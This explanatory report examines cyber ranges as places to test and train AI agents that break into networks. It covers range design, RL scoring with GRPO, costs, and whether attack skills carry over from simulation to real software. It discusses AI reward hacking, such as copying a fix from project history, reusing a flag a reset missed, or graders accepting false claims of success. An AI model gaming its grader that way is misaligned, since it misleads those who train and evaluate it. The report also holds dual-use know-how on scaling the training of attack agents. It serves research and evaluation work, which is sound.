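# Cyber ranges as training grounds for AI agents that attack networks

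## What is a cyber range, and how can the same one test and train an AI agent?

A cyber range is an isolated computer network where people practise attacks and defences, or measure how well others carry them out. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency, describes ranges as interactive copies of an organisation's network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet with its own web pages and email. A range may contain real hardware, virtual machines or both. Trainees can break into a copy of a company's systems without harming the company or committing a crime.

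Armed forces and teachers used cyber ranges before anyone used them for AI agents. The US National Cyber Range, for instance, began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agency's planners wanted a heavily instrumented network of fewer than 1,000 machines, and they modeled it partly on Fort Irwin, an army training ground in California.

The trainee can also be an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a command line. The agent issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun to build ranges to find out how far such agents get. The same range could also be used for training. A developer would let the agent attempt the break-in repeatedly, score each attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make whatever worked more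 likely.

A small office might have three machines on its network: an employee's workstation, a file server that holds shared documents, and a domain controller. The domain controller runs Active Directory, the Microsoft system that checks logins and decides what each account can access. An intruder has good reason to want the domain controller most, because control of Active Directory gives privileged access to every system and user under it, according to joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2024). The intruder might already control the workstation, perhaps because someone opened a malicious attachment. (AISI's ranges also assumed such a foothold, according to Ghanem.) The intruder might then find a password in a document on the file server, use it to reach an administrator's account, and from there take over the domain controller.

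### Ways of building the office network

The most faithful copy is an emulated network. Its builder installs real operating systems and software on virtual machines or containers (lighter packages that share one operating system's core) and connects them through virtual routers and firewalls. When the agent types a command, a real system executes it. The password is stored in an actual document, and the login fails if the agent gets a character wrong. In *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) built an emulated network with two segments. The outer segment has five ordinary users and two compromised machines, and the inner one has a file server and web services. They also wrote software that browses the web and opens shared files at irregular intervals, so that a defender must pick the attack out of everyday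 traffic. Emulated networks take more computing power than simulated ones and are harder to set up. Hürten and colleagues chose emulation anyway because its realism narrows the gap between the laboratory and a working network.

A simulated network exists only as data in a program's memory, with no operating systems. The office becomes three records, each listing who controls the machine, which passwords it holds, and which weaknesses it has. An attack changes an entry in a record. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced a simulator of this kind, CyberBattleSim. Each weakness in it has a condition for when it applies, a probability that the attack succeeds, and a result, such as a leaked password or control of the machine. The attacker's score rises with the value of each machine taken. In one toy network, the quickest way to take over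 every machine requires about 20 actions, and a person playing for the first time needs about 50. No attack code runs, which Microsoft considered a safeguard because an agent trained on such abstract moves can't be used directly on a real network.

In the simulated office, an agent picks "use the stored password on the domain controller" from a menu. In the emulated office, it has to find the document, recognise that one line of it is a password, and work out which account it opens. It may also find a way in that the builder never planned, which the simulation's fixed menu would not allow.

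Researchers accept the limits of simulation because it is fast and needs few resources. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) used CybORG, an environment for training network defenders that supports both approaches, in its simulated mode for efficiency and scale, though CybORG leaves out many of the actions a human defender can take. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the researchers trained a defending agent in a simulator because training on virtual machines would have taken too long, then tested it on a network with real software. This relied on transfer, the extent to which skill gained in one environment works in another.

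A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is smaller, usually a single machine or program. Its author hides a string of characters, the flag, behind some weakness, and the player wins by retrieving it. In the office example, the file server would stand alone, with a flag in a locked folder. Ghanem liked how easy these tasks are to grade, since a program only has to compare two strings, but he listed many things they leave out. Most run only on Linux. If there are several machines, each can usually see all the others, so there is little to explore, and there is rarely any monitoring to evade. Attacking a company also involves a lot of dull reconnaissance and dead ends, which CTF players would not enjoy but which AISI particularly wanted to measure. The institute therefore set up powerful servers that each host many virtual machines, with firewalls between them and the operating systems each scenario needs.

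Scores on CTFs and on ranges can differ a good deal for the same model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that this model, made by the company Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTFs. On a range called The Last Ones, a corporate network with an attack path of 32 steps, it got all the way through in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI estimated that the whole path would take a human 20 hours. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even those three successes tell little about a well-guarded company. (AISI calls the range an attack "simulation", though by Ghanem's account the institute builds its ranges from virtual machines with real software on them, which makes them emulated networks in the sense above.)

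### How a model learns from its attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how this works for language models. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take. A grader scores its attempt, and the training software uses the scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The RL environment consists of the permitted actions and everything that determines their effects.

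On the office network, the task is a written instruction to start from the workstation and gain administrator rights on the domain controller. The permitted actions are commands typed on the workstation. One complete attempt is called a rollout. It might run to hundreds of commands, and it ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its allowance. The record of all the commands and replies is called the trajectory. The grader, in this case a short program, returns 1 if the agent holds administrator rights on the domain controller and 0 if it doesn't. Other software then restores the three machines to their original state, and the next rollout begins.

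Because one score means little by itself, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, compares several rollouts of the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. (The usual version also divides by the spread of the scores.) The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the choices in the two successful rollouts more probable and those in the other six less probable. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed, as Barber and Denain point out. A score of 1 or 0 also doesn't show which of several hundred commands mattered. The algorithm reinforces the pointless commands in a successful rollout as strongly as the decisive ones, and the decisive ones stand out only over many rollouts.

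Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good examples. The developer picks the examples, such as the trajectories of the two successful break-ins, and adjusts the weights so the model becomes more likely to produce the same commands in the same situations. OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that supervised fine-tuning uses fixed "correct" answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader that scores every candidate response.

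This makes SFT much less demanding than RL. A single good trajectory is enough to train on, and it can come from the model itself, a stronger model or a human expert. RL needs repeated attempts with different outcomes and a grader that the developer can trust. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees saw SFT as the practical choice when good trajectories are readily available but reliable graders are not. However, RL can reinforce a route into the domain controller that no one has written down, provided the model sometimes finds it.

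### One set of parts for testing and training

Testing whether an agent can take over the office network and training it to do so both require a starting state, a set of permitted actions, a goal and an automatic score. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the parts of a test in terms that closely match those Barber and Denain report for training.

| Part | In the office network | Term in testing (Anthropic) | Term in training (Barber and Denain) |
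|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Three restored machines, agent on the workstation | Environment | Environment |
| Permitted actions | Commands on the workstation | Tools | Actions |
| Goal | Administrator rights on the domain controller | Task, with success criteria | Task, with a prompt |
| One attempt | One try at the break-in | Trial | Rollout |
| Score | A program checks the rights | Grader | Grader |
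| Use of the score | | Measures the agent | Updates the weights |

Only the last row differs. A good grader is equally important for testing and training. Anthropic distinguishes between what an agent reports and the state in which it leaves the environment. In its example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database contains no reservation. An agent on the office network might likewise claim to control the domain controller when it doesn't. If they accept that claim without checking, a tester will publish a wrong number and a trainer will teach the model to make false claims.

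Some software makes no distinction between testing and training. The company Prime Intellect opened a public library of environments, the *Environments Hub* (2025), for both. Prime Intellect argues in its documentation that RL environments and tests of agents are "basically the same thing", a dataset plus a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) plus scoring rules, and complains that open-source projects treat them as separate. The company offers training infrastructure, so it has a commercial reason to favor this view, but its code supports the claim. An environment built with Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* is one package that a developer can use for testing, training or generating synthetic data.

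Using the same range for testing and training has practical limits. Training takes many more attempts than testing, so a range that copes with ten careful trials may be too slow or too expensive to learn on. The two uses also overlap. Anthropic recommends tests partly because they give researchers a number to optimise against, and a developer who tries five versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores best on the office network has used the range to shape the product without updating any weights. Once a model has trained on a range, its score there is no longer comparable with earlier scores, because it may reflect familiarity with that range.

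### What developers use environments for

For their FAQ, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at RL environment companies, large AI developers and younger AI laboratories. They found three main uses for an environment: training a model with RL, comparing models on a standard test (a benchmark), and collecting successful trajectories for supervised fine-tuning.

Most demand for environments is for reinforcement learning (RL). An employee of one company that sells them guessed that it gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for RL as for benchmarks. But that company's customers come mostly for RL in the first place, and the guess covers environments in general, where the main subjects are code and office software, so it isn't an estimate for cyber ranges. It does suggest that realistic, automatically scored environments built for sale will mostly be used for training.

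It is harder to tell how much developers use RL and how much they use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the frontier lean towards SFT, because adding examples to a training mix is easier than getting large-scale RL to run. Another founder could not tell how much customers were doing RL rather than collecting trajectories. If sellers often don't know how customers use their environments, an outsider who knows only that a developer owns a cyber range is even less able to tell how it is used.

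So a range has the right parts to train an attacker. Whether a particular range can do so depends on how quickly it resets, how many copies can run at once, and how hard its grader is to fool. Only experiments can show whether agents that train on ranges get better at breaking into networks they have never seen, and a result from the defending side gives reason for caution. Hürten and colleagues trained a detector of malicious traffic on their emulated network. It worked well on traffic like its training data, but its performance collapsed when the mix of network protocols changed.

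*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites policy analysis that treats automated ranges as shared infrastructure for training and safety evaluation. Sharing realistic ranges looks attractive if they mostly help testers and defenders, but much less so if a few weeks of practice on one would make a freely downloadable model good at breaking into networks.

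## What must a range provide before an agent can learn from it?

A range must provide quick resets, many copies of the network and a grader that is right almost every time. It must also provide tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, on networks varied enough that it can't succeed by memorising one of them. The grader has to be this accurate because the training software acts on every score, including the wrong ones, and nobody reads more than a handful of the attempts. A researcher testing an agent on the three-machine office network, by contrast, can read the logs to check that each score was fair.

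How often it has to succeed depends on the training algorithm, and for the most popular one the answer is a short calculation.

### Why some attempts must succeed and others fail

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching a language model mathematics, introduced GRPO, the algorithm that compares several rollouts of one task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard way to train agents. To make the comparison, the training software computes an "advantage" for each rollout in the group:

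advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the scores in the group spread around their mean. The larger a rollout's advantage, the more strongly the software reinforces the choices made in it. In the earlier example of two successes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

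Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train a second neural network to predict the model's score, then compare each attempt's score with that prediction. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same task, which saves memory but requires more attempts. An extra attempt at a maths problem only requires the model to generate more text, but on a cyber range it also occupies a network of computers.

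Since a group with identical scores teaches the model nothing, a trainer needs to know how often the scores will differ. If each rollout succeeds with probability p and the group has G rollouts, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, one the model can learn from, is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's corporate range, and the grader checks only whether the agent finishes. Assume that each step has the same chance of success, regardless of what happened before, and that one failed step ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 3.4% of its rollouts (0.9³²). That gives about two successes in an average group of 64, and about 89% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. An agent that gets each step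 right 80% of the time finishes only 0.08% of its rollouts, or about one in 1,260. About 5% of its groups are mixed, and the computing power used on the other 95% is wasted.

| Success at each step | Rollouts that finish | Mixed groups of 64 | Mixed groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 89% | 24% |
| 95% | 19% | over 99% | 82% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% | 92% |

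The last column matters because researchers with modest budgets use small groups. *Trident* (2026), for instance, used groups of eight to train a language model on simulated networks.

People who build environments use similar thresholds. Several whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One said that once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a trainer might drop it for harder ones. For the 32-step attack, a pass rate of 2.5% corresponds to 89% success at each step, and 70% corresponds to 99%. An agent slightly too weak for the range therefore learns almost nothing from it, while one that just meets the minimum needs to improve by only ten percentage points per step before a trainer might move it to a harder range.

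Trainers want tasks of graded difficulty. One interviewee suggested a mix in which the model passes some tasks 0% of the time, some 5% and some 30%, so that the tasks it always fails come within reach as it improves. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, perhaps because the builder forgot to put the password on the file server. The founder of an environment company therefore wanted another person to solve such a task blind before anyone trained on it.

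The steps of a real attack aren't independent. An agent that doesn't know how to do step 12 will fail there in nearly every rollout, however easy the other 31 are. AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with that average would finish about one attempt in five. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but the result is consistent with a few steps being much harder than the rest. The table is too optimistic for a range like that.

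### Credit for getting part of the way

A trainer can start the agent closer to the goal if the range can restore saved states. From a state in which 24 of the 32 steps are already complete, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes 17% of its rollouts, so practically every group of 64 contains both successes and failures. Once the agent finishes reliably, the trainer moves the starting point back. One network then supplies tasks of many difficulties, but someone has to create and save all the intermediate states.

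Giving credit for intermediate steps is more common. A grader might award 1/32 of a point for each step. The agent with 80% success per step completes about four on average, but some rollouts stop at the first step and a few get past the tenth. Scores therefore differ within almost every group, and the model can learn from its better attempts long before it reaches the end.

*Mastermind* (2026) used milestones as graded feedback for GRPO on CyberGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent reproduces known software vulnerabilities. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trained a model on capture-the-flag tasks and combined small rewards for valid actions and penalties for errors into one score for the whole rollout. With only one score, GRPO still reinforces every command in a good rollout equally. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a variant, process supervision, which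 scores each step separately and credits each piece of the model's text with the normalised rewards of the steps that come after it. A pointless command still gets credit under this method unless it comes after the last rewarded step.

Intermediate credit changes which behaviour scores best. *Training integration*, documentation from Dreadnode, a company that offers network environments for training, lists default weights of +1.00 for final success, +0.35 for privilege escalation (gaining higher rights on a machine) and −1.00 for ending in an error. Suppose an agent has just gained higher rights, and carrying on will lead to either final success or an error. If stopping carries no penalty, the agent does better to stop whenever its chance of success is below one half. Dreadnode also scores agents that stall, which would move that threshold. Training could therefore produce an agent that is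 very good at gaining higher rights but then stops. An agent that earns credit each time it discovers a machine can also score well by scanning the same network repeatedly, unless the grader rewards each discovery only once.

CyGIL is an emulated network that Canada's defence research agency built for training attack agents. In the early experiments reported in *CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021), the agent lost a point for each action on each machine it was using and gained 99 only for the action that reached the goal. The researchers avoided intermediate rewards because they did not want the training to reflect their own ideas about how an attack should proceed. Two years later, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, collected data on CyGIL and sometimes added a high reward for moving successfully from one machine to another. That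 action failed so often that the agent needed the added reward to discover more paths.

### When the agent satisfies the grader without doing the task

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. An agent is reward hacking when it gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

In one of their examples, the agent receives a copy of a software project with a bug in it, and the grader runs tests that pass only if the bug is gone. The copy includes the project's history of changes. If the builder was careless, that history continues past the point where the task starts and includes the real fix. An agent that looks up the fix and copies it gets full marks without debugging anything. GRPO then reinforces looking up the fix, since it earns the same reward as debugging and probably succeeds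 more often.

A cyber range offers similar openings. A language model acting as grader may simply take the agent's word for it. A program that compares flags is harder to fool, but it depends on a complete reset. Suppose the agent copies the flag to its own workstation in one rollout and the reset misses the copy. In the next rollout it can "win" by opening a file on the machine where it starts. Some of Dreadnode's optional reward components check whether the output of a tool matches patterns typical of credentials, and text that merely looks like a password might match them too. (The company also offers a preset called "goal only".)

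Small grading errors do the most damage when real successes are rare. If a grader wrongly passes one failure in a thousand, the agent that finishes 0.08% of its rollouts would learn from more false successes than real ones. For the agent that finishes 3.4%, only about 3% of the successes would be false.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. A single success in a group of 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, whereas each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Training therefore strongly reinforces whatever the agent did in the single successful rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to remove the division because the division favours questions on which the answers vary little. But removing it also weakens the signal from problems that the model almost never solves, which may be the ones it can learn most from. On a long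 attack, a trainer would probably want to keep the extra weight if the grader is trustworthy, but it speeds up reward hacking if the agent can exploit the grader.

### How long the attempts take

Few researchers have published timings for emulated networks. CyGIL's are the most useful because they cover both attempts and resets. On a network of four machines, an average action took less than a second, an attempt took about 30 seconds and a reset took 3 seconds. On a network of nine machines, where the goal was the domain controller, some actions took up to two minutes, an attempt took 20 to 30 minutes and a reset took 40 seconds. The emulated network ran on one laptop and the training on another, so better hardware would shorten these times. The researchers were already testing servers and considering parallel copies of the network so that the agent could switch between them.

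On these figures, resetting adds little time, and the attempts themselves are the bottleneck. Suppose a training run uses 1,000 groups of 64 rollouts, or 64,000 attempts (a round number for illustration, since actual runs vary a great deal). At 25 minutes per attempt plus the reset, a single copy of the nine-machine network would need a little over three years. Finishing in a week would require about 163 copies, or nearly 1,500 virtual machines. The four-machine network would need 24 days on a single copy, so four copies would finish within a week.

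CyGIL's agents were also small neural networks that chose from a menu of actions almost instantly. A language model has to write its commands, and usually a good deal of reasoning too. If it writes 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at 100 tokens per second, the writing alone takes 83 minutes, during which the network is idle. The week-long run would then need nearly 700 copies.

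A simple agent may need fewer than 64,000 attempts, however. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), a follow-up on CyGIL, an agent cut its attacks from 80 actions to 24 after only 113 attempts on the emulated network, though it still needed a long time to approach the best possible attack. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) estimated that a million attempts, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take on the order of years. On a single copy, they would take 38 to 57 years.

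Agents can train much faster on a simulated network than on an emulated one. *CSLE* (2026), a platform for training security agents, takes several minutes to execute an attack or a defensive change on its emulated network and milliseconds on its simulated one. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) reports 250,000 steps per second on a reduced version of a simulated network. Li and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison by training agents on the nine-machine network and on a simulated copy of it. Two algorithms took 9 and 12 days on the emulated network and 17 and 26 minutes on the copy, so the copy was roughly 700 times faster.

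The researchers generated the fast copy from 157,000 recorded actions on the emulated network, so they had to do a good part of the slow work first. The method also suits an agent that picks from a fixed list of actions much better than one that can type any command, because a simulator built from records has no realistic reply to a command that nobody recorded. For language models, then, the choice is mostly between paying for many emulated copies and training on something smaller.

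### What the computing costs

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that a developer would soon spend $480 on computing for each task in each training run. It assumes that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens, that a million tokens cost $15, and that the model attempts each task in groups of 64, a size it attributes to DeepSeek-R1's training. If the developer reuses each task five times, it would spend $2,400 per task.

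The three wrote this for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, and the argument supports charging more for them. Some of the inputs are generous. In their experience, attempts at difficult tasks used about 100,000 tokens at the time, but they assumed 500,000 by projecting a growth trend one year ahead. The $15 was the price customers paid for output from Grok 4. That fairly measures what a developer gives up by training instead of selling the capacity, but it is more than the developer pays to run the model. With groups of eight, the same formula gives $60.

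The formula also assumes that every group is worth running. For the 32-step attack scored only at the end, each mixed group costs about $540 when the agent gets 90% of steps right and about $9,700 when it gets 80% right, excluding the cost of the virtual machines.

Long ranges can cost far more than that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the 32-step range, 200 times what Mechanize assumed. At $15 per million tokens, a full attempt would cost $1,500 and a group of 64 would cost $96,000. These figures are upper limits, because an attempt may end early and the allowance includes text the model reads, for which developers normally charge less than for text it writes. Even a tenth of $96,000 would be a lot to spend on one group, and a training run needs many groups.

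### One network or many

An agent that practises on the same office network thousands of times can memorise that the password is in the third document instead of learning how to search a file server. This is hard for the trainer to spot, because the score rises just as it would if the agent had learned to search.

CyGIL addresses a small part of the problem of agents memorising one network. It reports to the agent that it has found a username or an address, for example, but hides the actual value, because an agent that relied on exact values might fail on a network where one digit was different. A language model needs the actual values to write a working command, so its trainer has to change them at every reset instead of hiding them. Changing the names, addresses and passwords stops the agent from memorising those values, but it can still memorise the route from the workstation to the file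 server to the domain controller unless the layout and the weaknesses change too.

Simulators can generate many different networks with little effort. *NASimJax* (2026) trains agents across many generated networks so that they learn a general approach instead of individual attack paths. Jankowski's simulator also generates its networks and reserves some of them for testing. Varied environments are harder to build with real software, but developers can automate some of the work. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes 658 working capture-the-flag challenges in containers. Its software builds each one from public material in minutes, whereas an expert might have needed weeks.

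Erdil and colleagues argue that automatically generated tasks are less diverse and give weaker training signals, and they expected developers to move towards fewer, hand-crafted ones. For cyber ranges, the two views are compatible. Automatic variation works well to stop agents from relying on memorised passwords, but an agent trained on a hundred variants of one template still learns only one kind of network, and designing a different kind probably takes an expert.

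### Which ranges could train an agent as they stand

Single-machine capture-the-flag tasks come closest to providing what an agent needs to learn. They run in containers, a program can check the flag, and there are hundreds of them at different levels of difficulty. *Pentest-R1* used InterCode-CTF, an existing test of this type, directly as an RL environment.

CyGIL is also a reinforcement learning environment, but it is designed for small agents that choose from a list of predefined actions. Training a language model on its nine-machine network would require hundreds of copies of the network, and the model would learn only one layout.

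Game of Active Directory, a deliberately vulnerable lab maintained by the security company Orange Cyberdefense, has much the same limitation. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) used it to test an attack agent. The lab's five virtual machines form three domains (groups of machines and accounts under common administration). It is small enough to copy many times and could be one training network among others, but an agent trained only on this lab would mainly become good at attacking this particular network.

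The grader in AISI's 32-step range is better suited to RL than one might expect, because it records 32 milestones that a trainer could use as intermediate rewards. McFadyen and colleagues note that the models received no signals of partial progress during the test. Even if only final success were rewarded, a model that finishes three attempts in ten, as Claude Mythos Preview did, would produce both successes and failures in 94% of groups of eight attempts. The obstacles are that attempts are long and the range has only one network. SpecterOps, which designed and built ranges for AISI, says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that it can run concurrent copies at the scale needed for AI evaluation. Training might need several hundred copies, though, where evaluation might need ten.

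Without that capacity, a range of this size is more useful as a source of trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. The developer can collect them from a strong model and use them to train a weaker one that would never have finished on its own. Slow resets are acceptable, and a person can check every trajectory for reward hacking. The number of attempts required is also manageable. CTF-Dojo trained on just 486 successful trajectories, and a model that finishes three times in ten would need about 1,620 attempts to produce as many. These would all come from the same network, however, so they would teach much less than 486 solutions to different challenges.

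Dreadnode's documentation also describes offline RL, in which the developer stores each step of a trajectory with a reward and trains on the records later. The slow range then has to run only once, and failed attempts are useful too. However, the model can learn only from what earlier agents tried.

A well-funded developer could overcome most of these limits, but it would have to pay for several hundred copies of a large range and for the experts to keep changing what is inside them.

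## What did attack agents trained in simulated networks learn, and did it carry over?

The agents mostly learned which attack to try next, from a fixed menu, on the networks where they trained. This skill carried over to an emulated network when the simulator offered the same actions and closely matched that network. It often failed on networks that differed from the training ones, sometimes when only the addresses were different. The agents were small neural networks or tables of numbers that began with no information about computers. One had 4,684 parameters, while the language models that later attempted similar tasks have billions.

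### Choosing attacks from a menu

In CyberBattleSim, the attacker starts with control of one machine and sees only the parts of the network it has discovered. It can exploit a weakness on a machine it controls or on another machine, or log in to another machine with credentials it has found. Its reward is the value of each machine it takes over. Microsoft supplied a simple defender that reinstalls infected machines with fixed probabilities, though according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), the original version of CyberBattleSim had no interface for a defending agent to act through.

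Some learning algorithms reached human level on a toy network after repeated play, while others still performed poorly after 50 attempts. Microsoft's researchers checked whether an agent had just memorised its network by training it on a network of size 4 and running it on one of size 10. It did very well, but both networks had the same structure, so the agent only had to handle a larger version of what it had trained on.

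*The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents* (Drašar, Ruman and colleagues) compares four simulators and rates CyberBattleSim's abstraction "high" and CybORG's "moderately low", since CybORG also models operating systems, processes and files. CybORG's attackers see part of the network and choose from actions based on real tools such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. Whoever sets up the scenario decides what earns reward.

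CybORG is best known for the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. Entrants in the second had to build a defender for a network of three subnetworks, in which the attacker always started from the same place. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on the fourth challenge, CAGE-4, and rewarded them with the points the defender lost. The defender lost between 1 and 10 points each time the attacker disrupted a machine or made a legitimate user's request fail. Scanning the network or breaking into a machine earned nothing unless it led to disruption.

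### The argument that abstraction limits misuse

Microsoft considered CyberBattleSim's abstraction a safeguard, because nobody could use an agent trained in it directly on a real network. The argument is that agents trained in a less realistic simulation are less dangerous because less of what they learn carries over to real networks.

There is good support for the link between fidelity and transfer. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* gives an example of the gap between simulation and reality. A human attacker may have more than ten ways to discover what is on a network, each dependent on the network's configuration, but many simulators merge these into one action, "network discovery". An agent can learn when to pick that action without learning which method to use. Real actions also have unpredictable results, and even an expert may not know the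 complete state of a real network, so a simulator's rules for what happens next are bound to be incomplete.

Because the agent learns only abstract actions, it is useless to criminals, but also to companies that want to test their own defences. Microsoft listed the lack of realism among the simulator's limitations and invited other researchers to address it. This safeguard against misuse works only as long as nobody writes software that translates the abstract actions into real ones.

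### From simulation to real software

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) includes such a translator. It combines a simulator and an emulator that accept the same actions. (CybORG was meant to have an emulator too, but its developers told Janisch and colleagues that they had stopped work on it, and they never published it.) The agent sees the machines it has found and everything it has learned about them. It can scan a machine or a subnetwork, exploit a service, raise its privileges on a machine, or stop. Each step carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is for gaining privileged access to a machine that holds sensitive data. In the emulator, software turns each choice into a Metasploit command and converts the output into the form the agent saw in training.

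Training in the simulator took little time or computing power. The researchers ran 256 simulated networks in parallel, and a full experiment covered about 41 million actions in 20 hours on two processor cores. A single emulated network running one action per second would take 474 days to complete the same number.

They then ran a trained agent on an emulated network of ten virtual machines, which had one of the layouts from training. The agent broke into the first machine, used it to reach others behind a firewall, and found nothing sensitive on the next machine it compromised. It moved to a different subnetwork and recovered the sensitive file there within 17 steps. Unlike in the simulator, some exploits failed for no obvious reason and some connections dropped, but the agent tried again. This single run shows that transfer is possible, but not how often it works.

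In CyGIL, the agent sees only what its own commands return and is rewarded for taking over the domain controller. It has 16 attack techniques, which become several hundred actions once it specifies machines and accounts. Li and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms in a fast simulator they had generated from recordings of the emulated network, then moved the agents to the emulated network. All of the agents carried out the best possible attack, a sequence of at least six different actions, in more than 50 test attempts.

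Transfer could hardly have been better, but the agents were tested on the same network that had supplied the recordings. Agents couldn't learn the best attack in a simulator built from ten days of random actions, but they could in one built from the records of an agent that was itself learning. The follow-up study therefore alternated between the emulated network and the simulator. This took about 37 hours in total, nearly all of them on the emulated network, compared with 7 to 20 days for training entirely on that network. The resulting agent carried out the best attack in all 50 test attempts.

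These experiments weaken Microsoft's argument without refuting it. NASimEmu's agent trained on a fairly abstract simulator and still attacked real software, because the researchers had built the missing connection between the two. Building that connection is ordinary programming when the set of actions is fixed. But the agent added little to what an attacker could already do, since Metasploit contained the exploits and the agent only chose which to run and where. CyGIL's agents transferred perfectly because the researchers had recorded the target for days, which an outsider could rarely do to a company without being noticed.

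The abstractions also rule out some types of attack. NASimEmu assumes that an exploit works whenever the matching service is present, and its agents can't store or use passwords they find. It couldn't represent the break-in at the three-machine office, which depends on a password in a document.

### The same network with new addresses

An agent that will face unknown networks has to handle new layouts as well as the move from a simulator to an emulated copy. Janisch and colleagues tested this and found that the design of the agent's neural network made a large difference. A conventional design reserved a separate input for each of up to 30 machines, so what it learned about the machine in one position didn't apply to the others. A smaller design processed every machine in the same way. The two did about equally well on the layouts they had trained on, but the smaller one did better on layouts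 with a different size and structure.

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change, in which only the network's IP addresses differed. The researchers made six versions of a simulated company network in NetSecGame, trained agents on five and tested them on the sixth. Each version has five client machines, five servers and a firewall between them. The agent starts on a random client and has to find a particular set of data and send it to a machine on the internet. It sees the networks, machines, services, data and firewall blocks it has discovered, and it can scan a network, look for services or data, exploit a service, or send data out. It gains 100 points for success and loses 1 for each step, and an attempt ends after 100 steps.

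They compared three families of agent:

- Traditional RL agents, which learn by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. Two versions of a method called DQN described each possible action with 12 numbers, such as how many services a machine runs. A third agent, DDQN, used a language model's encoder to turn the full text description of the network, addresses included, into numbers.
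- Agents designed to handle change. A "conceptual" agent replaced addresses with roles, such as "a machine with this service open". Two others, MAML and Reptile, learned a starting point from which they could adapt quickly, and they alone could practise on the sixth network before the test.
- Language-model agents. The ReAct agent asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to reason about the situation and then pick an action, with no training on the game. LLM-BERT kept the reasoning step but left the choice of action to smaller models that had learned from records of the ReAct agent's play.

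| Agent | Success on familiar addresses | Success on new addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 6.0% |
| DQN, two versions | 25.2% and 35.4% | 2.1% and 2.5% |
| DDQN | 100% (disputed, see below) | 0% |
| Conceptual | about 95% in four of five training runs | 65.5% |
| MAML, after practice | – | 40.0% |
| Reptile, after practice | – | 2.8% |
| LLM-BERT | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| ReAct | – | 95.1% |

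(A dash means that there is no comparable figure.)

The traditional agents lost nearly all of their performance and did worse than random choice. DDQN failed because it treated a familiar network with new addresses as a different network. When the researchers plotted how its encoder represented the same network under four address ranges, the points formed four separate clusters. It is unclear how much performance DDQN lost, because the paper reports 100% success on all five training networks in its results section but zero success on a familiar network in a later section.

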